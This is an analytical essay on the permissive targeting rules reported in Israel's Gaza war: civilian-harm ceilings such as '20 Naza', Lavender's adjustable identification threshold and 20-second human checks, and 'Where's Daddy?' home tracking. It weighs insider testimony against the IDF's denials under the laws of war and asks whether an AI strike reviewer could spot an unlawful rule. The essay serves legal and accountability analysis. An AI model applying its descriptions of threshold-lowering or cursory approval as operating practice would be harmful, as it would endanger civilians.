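# Permissive Targeting Rules in Gaza and Whether an AI Reviewing Each Strike Could Recognize Them as Unlawful

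## Targeting rules, the laws of war and the review of a strike

Armed forces that bomb from the air work under targeting rules that specify whom officers may attack, how much proof they need and how many civilian deaths they may accept. During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, journalists reported that the Israeli military had set very permissive targeting rules and that AI systems supplied targets under them. Whether the reported rules were lawful is disputed.

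In a hypothetical case, an officer proposes to bomb a house where a suspected low-ranking fighter sleeps. The evidence against the man meets the required standard. The staff forecast eight civilian deaths, and the rule in force allows ten. A lawyer who compares the proposal with the rules will find nothing wrong. But the laws of war may forbid killing eight civilians to reach one junior fighter. If they do, the rule itself is at fault, and it will let other officers carry out the same kind of strike. The fault is harder to spot because some strikes under the same rule will be lawful, such as when the fighter is alone. Whether an AI system that took over the lawyer's check could recognize that the rule was illegal depends partly on how militaries approve strikes and partly on what the law requires of the people who approve them.

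Three Israeli systems recur in the reporting. Lavender reportedly scores Gaza residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks people the military has already marked and alerts operators when they reach a particular place, such as the family home. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, lists Lavender and the Gospel among tools that draw inferences from data. It treats them separately from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human intervention. With Lavender and the Gospel, a person working under targeting rules still approves the strike.

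### How a strike gets approved

Intelligence staff or planners first nominate a person, a building or a piece of equipment as a target and explain why it is worth attacking. To identify the target, analysts then have to show that it is what the nomination claims. For a person, this usually means evidence that he belongs to an armed group and some confirmation of where he is. The staff then forecast how many civilians the strike will kill. This collateral damage estimate depends on the weapon, the construction of the building and whatever the staff know about the people inside.

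Planners can still change the weapon at this point. In Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023), US Army lawyer John Merriam describes "weaponeering", in which planners adjust the size of the munition, the angle of attack and other factors to get the military effect they want with less damage to the surroundings. A smaller bomb changes the damage estimate, so planners may repeat both steps before the proposal reaches an officer who can approve it, refuse it or return it for more work.

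According to Merriam, lawyers from the International Law Department of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) review each target that planners propose. They determine whether it counts as a military objective, flag possible proportionality problems and advise on other prohibitions. Merriam learned this on a visit at the IDF's invitation, which also led to a longer academic study, Schmitt and Merriam's *The tyranny of context* (2015). He writes that he has no inside information on how the IDF is conducting strikes in the present war. His account is good evidence of how the process was meant to work before the war, but much weaker evidence of what happened once the number of targets rose.

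The reviewer of a proposed strike sees only a strike file, which covers the target, the evidence, the location, the expected civilian deaths and the weapon. Human Rights Watch warns that when software has produced the entries, the decision-maker applies the law to a description of the situation that he or she cannot test. A forecast of three deaths looks the same in the file whether an analyst watched the building for a day or a program divided a neighborhood's population by its number of homes.

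### Standing rules

A general cannot personally decide on hundreds of strikes a day, so senior commanders authorize lower-ranking officers to approve strikes within certain limits and keep the remaining decisions for themselves. These limits are standing rules, which are instructions that govern many future strikes. Formal rules of engagement consist largely of standing rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines rules of engagement as official directives to forces on when, where, how and against whom they may use force. A commander can also set a standing rule in a briefing or over the telephone.

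Two kinds of standing rule matter most for Gaza. A civilian-harm ceiling is the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which an officer may approve a strike. An identification threshold is the score or level of proof at which the military treats a person as a lawful target.

An order to hit one target, by contrast, concerns a known place and time, the officer who receives it can check the facts against the law, and it has no further effect after the strike. The author of a standing rule does not know the future targets, who will be near them, or the military value of any single strike. The officer who applies the rule months later may know all of this but did not choose the number. Each can believe that the other has done the legal weighing.

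A ceiling can also be read in two ways. If a ceiling of ten is a limit on authority, an officer must send any strike expected to cause more than ten deaths to a superior, and must still judge whether six deaths, or one, would be too many for the target in front of him. If it is a permission, he can treat any number up to ten as acceptable. The wording may be identical in both cases, so only the people who worked under it can say how they understood it.

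### What the law requires of an attack

The main text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but they are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. Merriam reports that both countries think most of the Protocol's targeting rules restate custom, with some exceptions, such as its limits on environmental damage.

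**Distinction.** Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. States disagree with the ICRC about who counts as a civilian in a group like Hamas. Merriam explains that Israel treats every member of Hamas's armed wing as a lawful target based on membership alone, while the ICRC would allow only members with a continuous combat function to be targeted on that basis. On the Israeli view, an identification threshold therefore needs to establish only that a person is a member, not what the person does.

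Evidence of membership is often uncertain. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian." Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article gives a percentage. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, trace the drafting in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023). The negotiators deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" for persons, in part to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. Nasu and Watts conclude that the rule requires honest action on the available information, without a court's burdens of proof. Britain reads the rule as covering only "substantial doubt," and Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. On such readings, the law sets no single level of certainty for every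 strike, whereas an identification threshold does.

According to Merriam, Israel accepts the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) as customary law and applies a standard of reasonableness in the circumstances. From 2015 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption, but the July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Nasu and Watts, who are critical of the change, call the presumption's customary status unsettled. That dispute has limited practical importance for Israel, since its military accepts the rule, but it is still an open question how much doubt triggers the presumption.

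**Proportionality.** Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." In *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) find that the rule applies as customary law both in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups, so it applies however lawyers classify the fighting in Gaza. Merriam writes that Israel accepts the rule in full, and the United States accepts it too.

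CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defense center that also publishes guidance on the laws of war, describes the test as the assessment a reasonable military commander would make in good faith before the attack, using the information reasonably available from all sources. So a strike that kills twenty people may have been lawful if nobody could have expected more than two deaths, and a strike that kills nobody may have been unlawful.

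There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Merriam asks what the "value" of a small group of Hamas fighters is and does not give a figure. He expects Israeli commanders to place a very high value on rocket launchers and on targets whose destruction would help recover hostages, and he thinks this can properly affect what counts as excessive. Two conscientious officers could disagree about whether the same civilian harm is excessive. But the rule always requires comparing that harm with the military advantage, and a civilian-harm ceiling specifies only the harm. A military can partly address this by setting separate ceilings for junior fighters and senior commanders, but it is still assigning a value to a category of target before anyone knows what a particular strike would achieve.

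**Precautions.** Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must be cancelled or suspended. Attackers must also give effective warning where circumstances permit and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least. A strike can therefore pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful, for instance if the attacker could have gained the same military advantage with a smaller bomb or by waiting until the family had left.

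Much depends on what counts as "feasible." Merriam stresses that time and surveillance are scarce in large-scale combat and that commanders must decide with the information they have. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances but argues that a military cannot use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure by adopting AI that generates targets faster than people can verify them. This is an advocacy organization's interpretation, not a court ruling, but it is a strong argument against a standing rule, because the person who writes the rule usually has more time to think than the officer who approves a strike at night.

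Israel accepts as customary law the parts of Article 57 that require commanders to refrain from disproportionate attacks and to cancel them, and Merriam treats the wider duty to take feasible precautions as binding on the IDF. When the US Department of Defense announced its 2023 manual, it also described feasible precautions to verify targets as an obligation, but insisted that the law lets commanders decide quickly, based on good-faith assessments.

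### When a breach becomes a crime

A state can break these rules without any individual being guilty of a crime. Under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, the accused must have intentionally launched the attack knowing that it would cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated." The Protocol prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause merely "excessive" harm. The Statute also adds the word "overall," which makes it easier for a defendant to point to benefits beyond the single target. A strike that causes excessive but not clearly excessive harm is therefore unlawful, but a prosecutor could not charge it under this article. The crime also appears only in the Statute's list for international armed conflicts, not in its list for conflicts with armed groups,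 so the classification of the war matters a great deal here, unlike under custom.

Soldiers who carry out a criminal attack may argue that they were following orders. Article 33 of the Statute allows this defense only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey, the soldier did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly, meaning plainly, unlawful. The article treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. It does not do so for war crimes, so a court trying a disproportionate attack would have to decide whether that particular order was manifestly unlawful.

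Israeli military law has its own doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order. *Black flag at a crossroads*, a study of the case, traces it to the 1957–58 trial over the massacre at Kafr Qasim, where Israeli soldiers killed 49 Arab villagers, many of them returning from their fields unaware of a new curfew. Judge Benjamin Halevy said the illegality must wave "like a black flag" over the order as a warning (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2016). A further passage of the judgment, in Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*, excludes illegality that is merely formal or obscure.

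The order to shoot people at Kafr Qasim was manifestly unlawful. It is harder to say whether a civilian-harm ceiling, which is a number, can be manifestly unlawful too.

### Three levels of legal review

Strike-level review means checking one proposed strike based on its strike file. The reviewer may ask whether the strike complies with the standing rules or whether it complies directly with the law, and an AI could be built to answer either question. The answers are normally the same, but they differ when a standing rule permits something the law forbids.

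The review of new weapons happens earlier. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that this duty arguably binds non-parties as custom. They conclude that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of such a review, and that the problem lies in how the military uses them, particularly the volume of targets and the speed. They also describe how the American system Maven began as a tool for analyzing video, until operators who experimented with it turned it to targeting, which an approval for video analysis would not have covered. Similarly, software that scores people by their likely membership in an armed group may be unobjectionable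 as a way of deciding whom to investigate further, but become dangerous when a commander orders that everyone above a certain score be treated as a target. That order is a standing rule, which someone can change quickly without changing the software.

Rule-level review checks whether officers who faithfully follow a standing rule will end up making unlawful attacks. The reviewer needs information that no single strike file contains: how often the threshold marks a civilian as a fighter, what killing a typical member of the target category achieves, and how many strikes the rule is likely to produce. The Protocol sets out no procedure for this review comparable to the one in Article 36. Human Rights Watch states that rules of engagement must always accord with the laws of war. That settles the standard, but each military still decides who applies it, when, and whether that person can stop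 a rule that a senior commander wants.

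## What Israeli insiders said the targeting rules were

Most of what the public knows about the standing rules in Gaza comes from Israeli soldiers and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. +972 Magazine, an online magazine of Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the first detailed accounts in the war's first two months. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz later found their own sources. In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* featured 24 soldiers with their faces and voices disguised. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Officers also use it as a unit, so a strike that kills 15 civilians is "15 Naza."

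### The Gospel and the target files

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of them from the air force. Several of those quoted had worked on earlier wars, so their accounts are better evidence of the old rules than of the new ones.

Five of the sources said that intelligence staff know in advance how many civilians a strike on a home may kill, and that the number appears in the target file under "collateral damage." Commanders then issue a general directive, such as "Collateral Damage 5," which one source said allowed officers to "act on all target files that are five or less." The directive limits how many expected civilian deaths are allowed per strike, and it applies to files that analysts have already prepared. If a commander raises the limit from five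 to ten, strikes on all targets with a forecast of six to ten deaths are immediately permitted, although nobody has reviewed those targets again.

A security official who had taken part in earlier operations remembered the label differently. In his time, a house marked Collateral Damage 5 was approved as a target only if the staff knew that a senior Hamas commander lived there. While the source who described the general directive understood the number as a permission, this official understood it as a limit on authority, and in his time someone still asked what the strike would achieve.

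The same sources described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends targets to attack, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when a war starts, so the homes it helps to find belong mostly to relatively junior men. A person looks at each target before the attack but, according to a former intelligence officer, need not spend long on it. A source from the unit that prepares the targets said the staff work through a checklist and feel that their superiors judge them by how many targets they produce. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an Israeli news site on the record that the system produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas analysts had once produced about 50 a year. The anonymous sources gave little detail on how the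 software picks a building.

They also described a rule for high-rises and public buildings, which the army calls "power targets." Before the war, the rule allowed strikes on these only after everyone had left, which took two or three hours and involved phone calls, warning missiles and drone footage. Analysts therefore compiled the files on the assumption that no civilians would die. +972 Magazine found at least two residential high-rises that Israel bombed without warning in the first weeks of the war. It assumes, but could not confirm, that they were power targets. If it is right, the files' estimate of zero civilian deaths depended on an evacuation requirement that officers had dropped.

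### How Lavender turns scores into targets

Four months later the journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the second system in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The article draws on six intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the current war and used AI to generate targets for assassination. The Guardian published the same testimony in a report that Ednews reposted, so +972 and the Guardian count as one body of evidence.

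The officers said that in earlier wars, "human target" meant a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Before adding someone to that list, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank, find out where he lived and establish when he was there. After 7 October, they said, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Officers could do these checks for a few dozen men, but not for tens of thousands. One senior officer said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members before the war.

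To fill the gap, staff gave the Lavender software data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they had in common. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The officers did not list the characteristics, but a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. Its examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

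A person becomes a target only if their score is above a cut-off that someone chooses, called the identification threshold. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said, "In a day without targets, we attacked at a lower threshold." Four of the six officers gave a figure of 37,000 marked people. This is the peak number of people above the threshold at one setting, not the number the army attacked. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defense workers.

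The best-known error rate comes from a test about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. The sample was large enough, since with 300 names chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points either way. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them did not belong there.

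There are good reasons to doubt that the 10 percent error rate held. One is that lowering the threshold can raise it. In an invented example, a threshold of 90 yields 10,000 names, 1,000 of them wrong. A commander lowers it to 80, which adds 5,000 people with weaker evidence against them, 2,000 of them wrong. The error rate doubles to 20 percent, but officers may still quote the 10 percent from the original test.

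The test also measured "affiliation with Hamas," which is broader than membership in its military wing. A policeman on the Hamas government's payroll could be counted as a correct result, even though Israel's own view of the law is that working for that government does not make him a fighter. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. That taught the software to treat some civilians' communication patterns as signs of militancy.

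Lavender could correctly identify a man as a militant even though his son or brother now had his phone, and B. said that most of the system's mistakes came from such cases. Checking names against membership would not necessarily reveal these mistakes. Other errors involved relatives of militants and people who shared a name and nickname with one.

The law sets no percentage for doubt, but if an army lowers its threshold because it has run out of targets, the change has nothing to do with how much doubt there is about a particular man.

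### The twenty-second check and "Where's Daddy?"

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could have cleared all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. According to the sources, the only human check required for a junior target was confirming that he was male, since the military wings have no women. Often this meant listening to a voice. The check would catch a woman using a militant's phone, but it would not show whether a man was a civilian.

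Some of the officers defended this. One argued that in a war it made sense to spend an analyst's time only on senior commanders and to accept the machine's margin of error for the rest. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The military denies the officers' whole account and says that an analyst examines each target independently, a claim discussed in the next section.

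To find the men on the list, officers entered their names in tracking programs, including "Where's Daddy?" The programs followed thousands of people at once. When a tracked man entered his home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. In the first two weeks, the sources said, officers entered several thousand names, including those of all members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and everyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. A few weeks later they were tracking everyone Lavender had marked. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that "such decisions were not made at high levels."

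This choice affected the civilian toll because a man's family is usually at home with him. The officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten other people, most of them women and children. Software that tracks a man's movements could also show when he was away from his family, but the sources said that in practice it was easier to link people to houses than to find them elsewhere.

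The army chose the weapon according to the target's rank. Three officers said that it killed junior targets only with unguided bombs, which are cheap and bring down the whole house. It did not strike junior targets who lived in high-rises, because hitting a single apartment would take an expensive precision weapon. In the process that Merriam described before the war, planners adjust the weapon to reduce harm to civilians. Here the army chose the bomb by price first and used the ceiling only to decide whether the strike could go ahead.

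### The number of civilians officers could accept

Two of the six officers said how many civilians could be killed for each junior militant in the first weeks. One put the limit at 20 and the other at 15. The sources said it applied to all such men regardless of rank, age or importance, and that nobody separately weighed what each death would achieve. A. called killing Hamas soldiers "clearly permitted and legitimate" but objected to the permission to kill many civilians alongside each one. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," A. said.

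The numbers were far higher for senior commanders. B. recalled that the staff knew the 2 December 2023 strike on a battalion commander in Shuja'iya would kill more than 100 civilians. Another source said the army approved about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, whose location it knew only imprecisely. An officer whom Abraham calls D. remembered a set calculation with one number for a brigade commander, another for a battalion commander "and so on."

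For its December 2024 investigation, The New York Times interviewed a much larger group of more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets. It found that in the hours after the Hamas attack, the high command issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets at the risk of killing up to 20 civilians. According to a Reuters summary in Nukta, the order meant the military could hit an ordinary fighter at home among relatives and neighbors, where previously it would have waited until he was alone outside. Common Dreams says nobody had reported the order before. According to The Forward, the military told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had kept within the law.

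The Times also reported that for a few days in October, all strikes in Gaza combined could endanger up to 500 civilians a day, until commanders removed the limit. It is the only rule in this reporting that capped the combined risk to civilians from multiple strikes. The limit was much tighter than it sounds. Twenty-five strikes at the ceiling of 20 would have reached it, and by the military's own count Israel hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or more than 400 a day. At that rate, the limit allowed an average of slightly more than one civilian per target. After it was removed, an officer could approve a strike expected to kill 20 people without anyone having to check how many similar strikes other officers had approved that day.

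Haaretz published testimony from people closer to the moment of firing. Palestinian Information Center's *من “نازا” إلى غرف القصف* (2026), an Arabic summary from a partisan outlet, reports that four insiders described wider rules for choosing targets, as does *Haaretz* (2026), from the Bosnian daily Oslobođenje. One insider, a drone operator, said that from the start of the war his unit could attack anyone the army linked to Hamas, now or in the past, and could carry out strikes expected to harm up to 20 uninvolved people without asking a senior officer outside the strike cell. The scale for expected harm had steps at zero, 5, 10, 20 and 40 people. Strikes above the set limits went to higher levels for approval, and the largest went to the chief of staff.

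One of these went to the chief of staff in October 2023. Intelligence placed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari in a tunnel under the Jabalia refugee camp, but did not show which of several large buildings he was beneath. According to a soldier who worked in the strike cells, the army decided to bring down every building above the tunnel without warning so that Biari could not escape. Another participant said the forecast toll was 250 to 300 people, which the army disputes. By contrast, an officer could reach the ceiling of 20 repeatedly without anyone as senior as the chief of staff looking at the result.

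### What *NAZA* added

*NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) is the largest set of filmed interviews, and it overlaps with the earlier reporting. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender report, directed it with Rachel Szor. They say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and published some of the testimony almost immediately in +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. A witness in the film who repeats a figure from 2024 may be the same person who gave it then.

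The film does support the earlier accounts of the ceiling. "Twenty Naza became a benchmark," one man says in a passage quoted by The National (2026). The highest approval he remembers was 500 civilians for one target. That figure is separate from the daily limit and rests on his memory alone. *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (Eichner, 2026) reports that a senior Israeli pilot has denied that any such strike was approved. Another witness, who helped develop Lavender, says he felt uncomfortable about it but that someone else would have done the work.

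*Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, a Reuters report (Balmer, 2026), adds new claims about what counted as evidence for an attack. Officers described a system that used data from thousands of hacked mobile phones, and said the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone would be enough to trigger an airstrike. They also described no-go zones whose boundaries residents did not know. Soldiers had told Haaretz something similar in December 2024 about the Netzarim corridor, a strip of land across Gaza. The AFP account, *Israel media report accuses troops of indiscriminate killing of Gaza civilians*, quotes a battalion commander as calling anyone who crossed the line a terrorist, with no exceptions. AFP could not verify this independently, and the military rejected it. If these accounts are accurate, ground troops also had an identification threshold, which was whether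 a person had crossed a line on a map.

### How the rules changed

The table lists the numbers that insiders reported. Some sources spoke of civilians a strike would kill, and others of those it would harm or endanger. Officers may not have distinguished between these terms.

| Date | Target | Civilians at risk | Who could approve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Junior militants | None | Not reported | +972 Magazine, Lavender report |
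| Before October 2023 | Homes marked Collateral Damage 5 | Up to 5, if a senior commander lived there | Not reported | +972 Magazine, Gospel report |
| Before October 2023 | Senior officials | Dozens | Not reported | +972 Magazine, Gospel report |
| From 7 October 2023 | A wide range of military targets, including ordinary fighters at home | Up to 20 per strike | Mid-ranking officers | New York Times, in Nukta |
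| A few days in October 2023 | All strikes in Gaza together | Up to 500 a day, then no daily limit | High command set the limit | New York Times |
| First weeks of the war | Junior militants, including those Lavender marked | Up to 15 or up to 20 | Officers, without special permission | +972 Magazine, Lavender report |
| After the first week | Junior militants | 5, later raised again | Not reported | +972 Magazine, Lavender report |
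| From the start of the war | People linked to Hamas, now or in the past | Up to 20 | The strike cell | Haaretz, in Palestinian Information Center |
| 17 October 2023 | A brigade commander | About 300 | "The army" | +972 Magazine, Lavender report |
| 31 October 2023 | A senior commander in Jabalia | 250 to 300 (disputed) | Chief of staff | Haaretz, in Palestinian Information Center |
| 2 December 2023 | A battalion commander | More than 100 | Not reported | +972 Magazine, Lavender report |
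| Not reported | One target | 500 (disputed) | Not reported | *NAZA*, in The National |

The insiders may remember the years before 2023 as stricter than they were. In 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, and killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. After the outcry, the army used a much smaller bomb the following year on a meeting of Hamas leaders, who survived. But by 2014 it was bombing family homes regularly, and +972 Magazine reports that about a quarter of the civilians who died in that war belonged to families whose homes Israel had hit. The reported rule may have allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants, but the army did not apply that limit to strikes on homes in general.

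General Peter Gersten, who served in the American campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the number of civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. He said a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. On these figures, a mid-ranking Israeli officer in October 2023 could approve more civilian deaths for an ordinary fighter than an American general could approve alone.

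The officers disagree about how the limit on civilian deaths changed during the war. B. said that for strikes on junior militants it was 15 in the first week, though "you didn't really count people" in the houses. It then fell to five, which made attacks very difficult because a whole family at home would exceed it, and later it rose again. A. remembered a limit of 20 for most of A.'s service, with a reduction only afterwards. E., another of the six, said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. The officers may have worked in different rooms in different weeks. E. was also describing how often the army attacked, which can fall without any change in the limit.

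B.'s account is legally troubling. If the ceiling went from 15 to five and up again within weeks, the law can hardly have required each of those numbers, and the value of killing one junior fighter probably did not change with them. A commander could answer that the coming ground invasion made every fighter more dangerous. B. did not mention any such reasoning, but he remembered constant pressure to bring more targets.

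The authority to approve strikes also changed. In AFP's account of the 2024 Haaretz report, soldiers said that division commanders had been given the power to order air strikes that only the top of the army could approve before. Later, Ynet's *Gaza war exposes rifts within IDF over civilian casualties* described a dispute over collateral damage between the Air Force and Southern Command, which directs the fighting in Gaza. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Gaza strikes to require chief of staff's approval amid policy changes* cited an Army Radio report that all strikes would now need approval from the chief of staff instead of a division commander. By the end of that month, Southern Command could again approve strikes on at least one category of target, people who launch kites from Gaza and those who direct them, according to Shoval (2026), *Israel changes targeted-killing policy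 against Hamas in Gaza*.

### Where the reporting teams agree

The ceiling of 20 has the broadest support. Abraham's sources, the Times and Haaretz all report that it applied at the opening of the war to strikes that fairly junior officers could approve. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a note from the conflict monitor whose data the Times used, also describes the targets as relatively low-level. Abraham's sources and Haaretz agree that commanders approved strikes on senior figures that were forecast to kill hundreds of civilians.

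The reporters also agree that the forecasts were weak. The Times found that the military often relied on a crude statistical model, and Abraham's sources said that automated software miscounted the people in each household. The Washington Post, in an article carried by NZ Herald, reported that the estimates came from data-mining software and that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not state whether a human analyst or an AI system had produced a finding. Human Rights Watch (2024) found some documentary evidence of the data behind such systems in files that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. The files seemed to come from a system for monitoring the evacuation of Gaza. A ceiling on deaths works only if the forecast is accurate. If the model puts eight people in a house that holds 25, a strike that kills everyone inside would still pass a ceiling of 20.

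The 37,000 names, the 10 percent error rate, the check for a male voice and the workings of "Where's Daddy?" all come from Abraham's six officers, and the 20-second figure comes from B. alone. One part of their account of Lavender, the ranking with an adjustable cut-off, has outside support from before the controversy began. In a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described a system that compares people with known militants and ranks them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, while stressing that people make the final decisions. Only B. has described officers lowering the cut-off on slow days.

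Newspapers that agree may also be relying on the same witnesses. An officer who spoke to Abraham in 2024 could have spoken to the Times a few months later, and nobody outside the newsrooms can check. The Palestinian Information Center notes that Haaretz does not present all four of its witnesses as having taken part in *NAZA*, so some may have. The Times drew on more than 100 people, so it is unlikely to have relied only on a smaller outlet's sources. This is the best reason to treat its findings as a second body of evidence.

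Screen Daily describes the people in *NAZA* as having supplied intelligence or technical expertise to those who ordered the strikes. A military official told i24NEWS, in *IDF* (2026), that they had all worked in the first of seven stages of targeting, without access to the later ones. If that is true, they could not have known whether a lawyer or a commander later stopped a strike. This objection applies less to the Lavender report, because A. worked in a target operation room and another of Abraham's sources claimed to have personally authorized attacks on hundreds of homes. It applies even less to the Haaretz soldiers, who worked in strike cells or flew drones.

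Abraham and Szor write that some of their witnesses spoke out of guilt or shame and others out of pride in their work. People who admit to taking part in what they consider crimes are generally credible about their own role, but less so when they say the rules left them no choice, since that shifts the blame to whoever wrote the rules.

The previous section left open whether officers read a ceiling as a limit or as a permission. A. and the Haaretz drone operator, who were in a position to know, both describe a permission. But an officer may remember the number from a briefing and forget a sentence that told him to weigh each strike, and nobody can tell from a ceiling how many strikes came near it. A. also says the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" to so high a number. If so, someone with legal training had considered the rule itself and let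 it stand.

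## The Israeli military's account and the work of its lawyers

The Israeli military denies that it had the rules these officers describe, but accepts that it changed its regulations after 7 October 2023 and that the forecast of civilian deaths affected who could approve a strike. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how commanders used the numbers and whether anyone, including the military's own lawyers, properly examined each strike beforehand.

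### Lavender as a database

In its main statement on these systems, published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) rejects as "completely false" the claims that Lavender and the Gospel select targets on their own and that the military uses them to strike in ways that break international law. It describes the Gospel as a tool that combines separate sets of data and suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to examine. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target.

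A standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate requires a trained analyst to examine the evidence and decide whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target, and an authorized intelligence officer to approve that decision. Neither may rely on the software alone, however accurate it is. Other staff then plan the strike, and an operational commander decides whether to carry it out. The military also told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by NZ Herald, that the tools had if anything reduced collateral damage.

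The officers in the Lavender report said that a person approved each target, but only after a cursory check, so much of the IDF's account answers a claim they did not quite make. Both accounts could be true, because the IDF describes what its procedure requires and the officers described what they did. The IDF does not say how long an analyst should spend on a target. It also does not say whether Lavender gives people scores, as the officers described, and calling Lavender a database does not rule that out.

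Three officers told The New York Times that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF (2025) replied that it was "currently unaware" of such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It suggested that the officers might not have known about later checks and pointed out that the Times had not called the practice a general trend.

If the three officers are right, those units followed a rule in practice that contradicted the written one. A reviewer who had the written procedure would have had grounds to reject their targets, but only if the strike file showed that Lavender was the only evidence. If the file listed the target only as a "confirmed militant," the reviewer would have had no reason to object.

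### Thresholds as limits on authority

The IDF says it never approves a number of civilian deaths in advance. It says its procedures require commanders to assess military advantage and civilian harm for each strike individually and do not let them approve strikes by category. When the Times reported that officers could risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike, the IDF replied that the newspaper had misread the regulations. It said the thresholds determine how senior the approving officer must be, and that even when expected deaths fall below a threshold, the officer must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. It called this standard practice in Western militaries.

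Outside defenders of the IDF make the same argument in The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*. They regard thresholds as a precaution because they send the strikes that endanger the most civilians to commanders with more experience and a wider view of the battle.

That is a convincing explanation of why armies have thresholds, but how much protection they give depends on where the army sets them. If it raises a threshold, more strikes lose the senior scrutiny meant to protect civilians. The insiders complained about strikes below the threshold, but the IDF's defenders explain only how those above it are handled.

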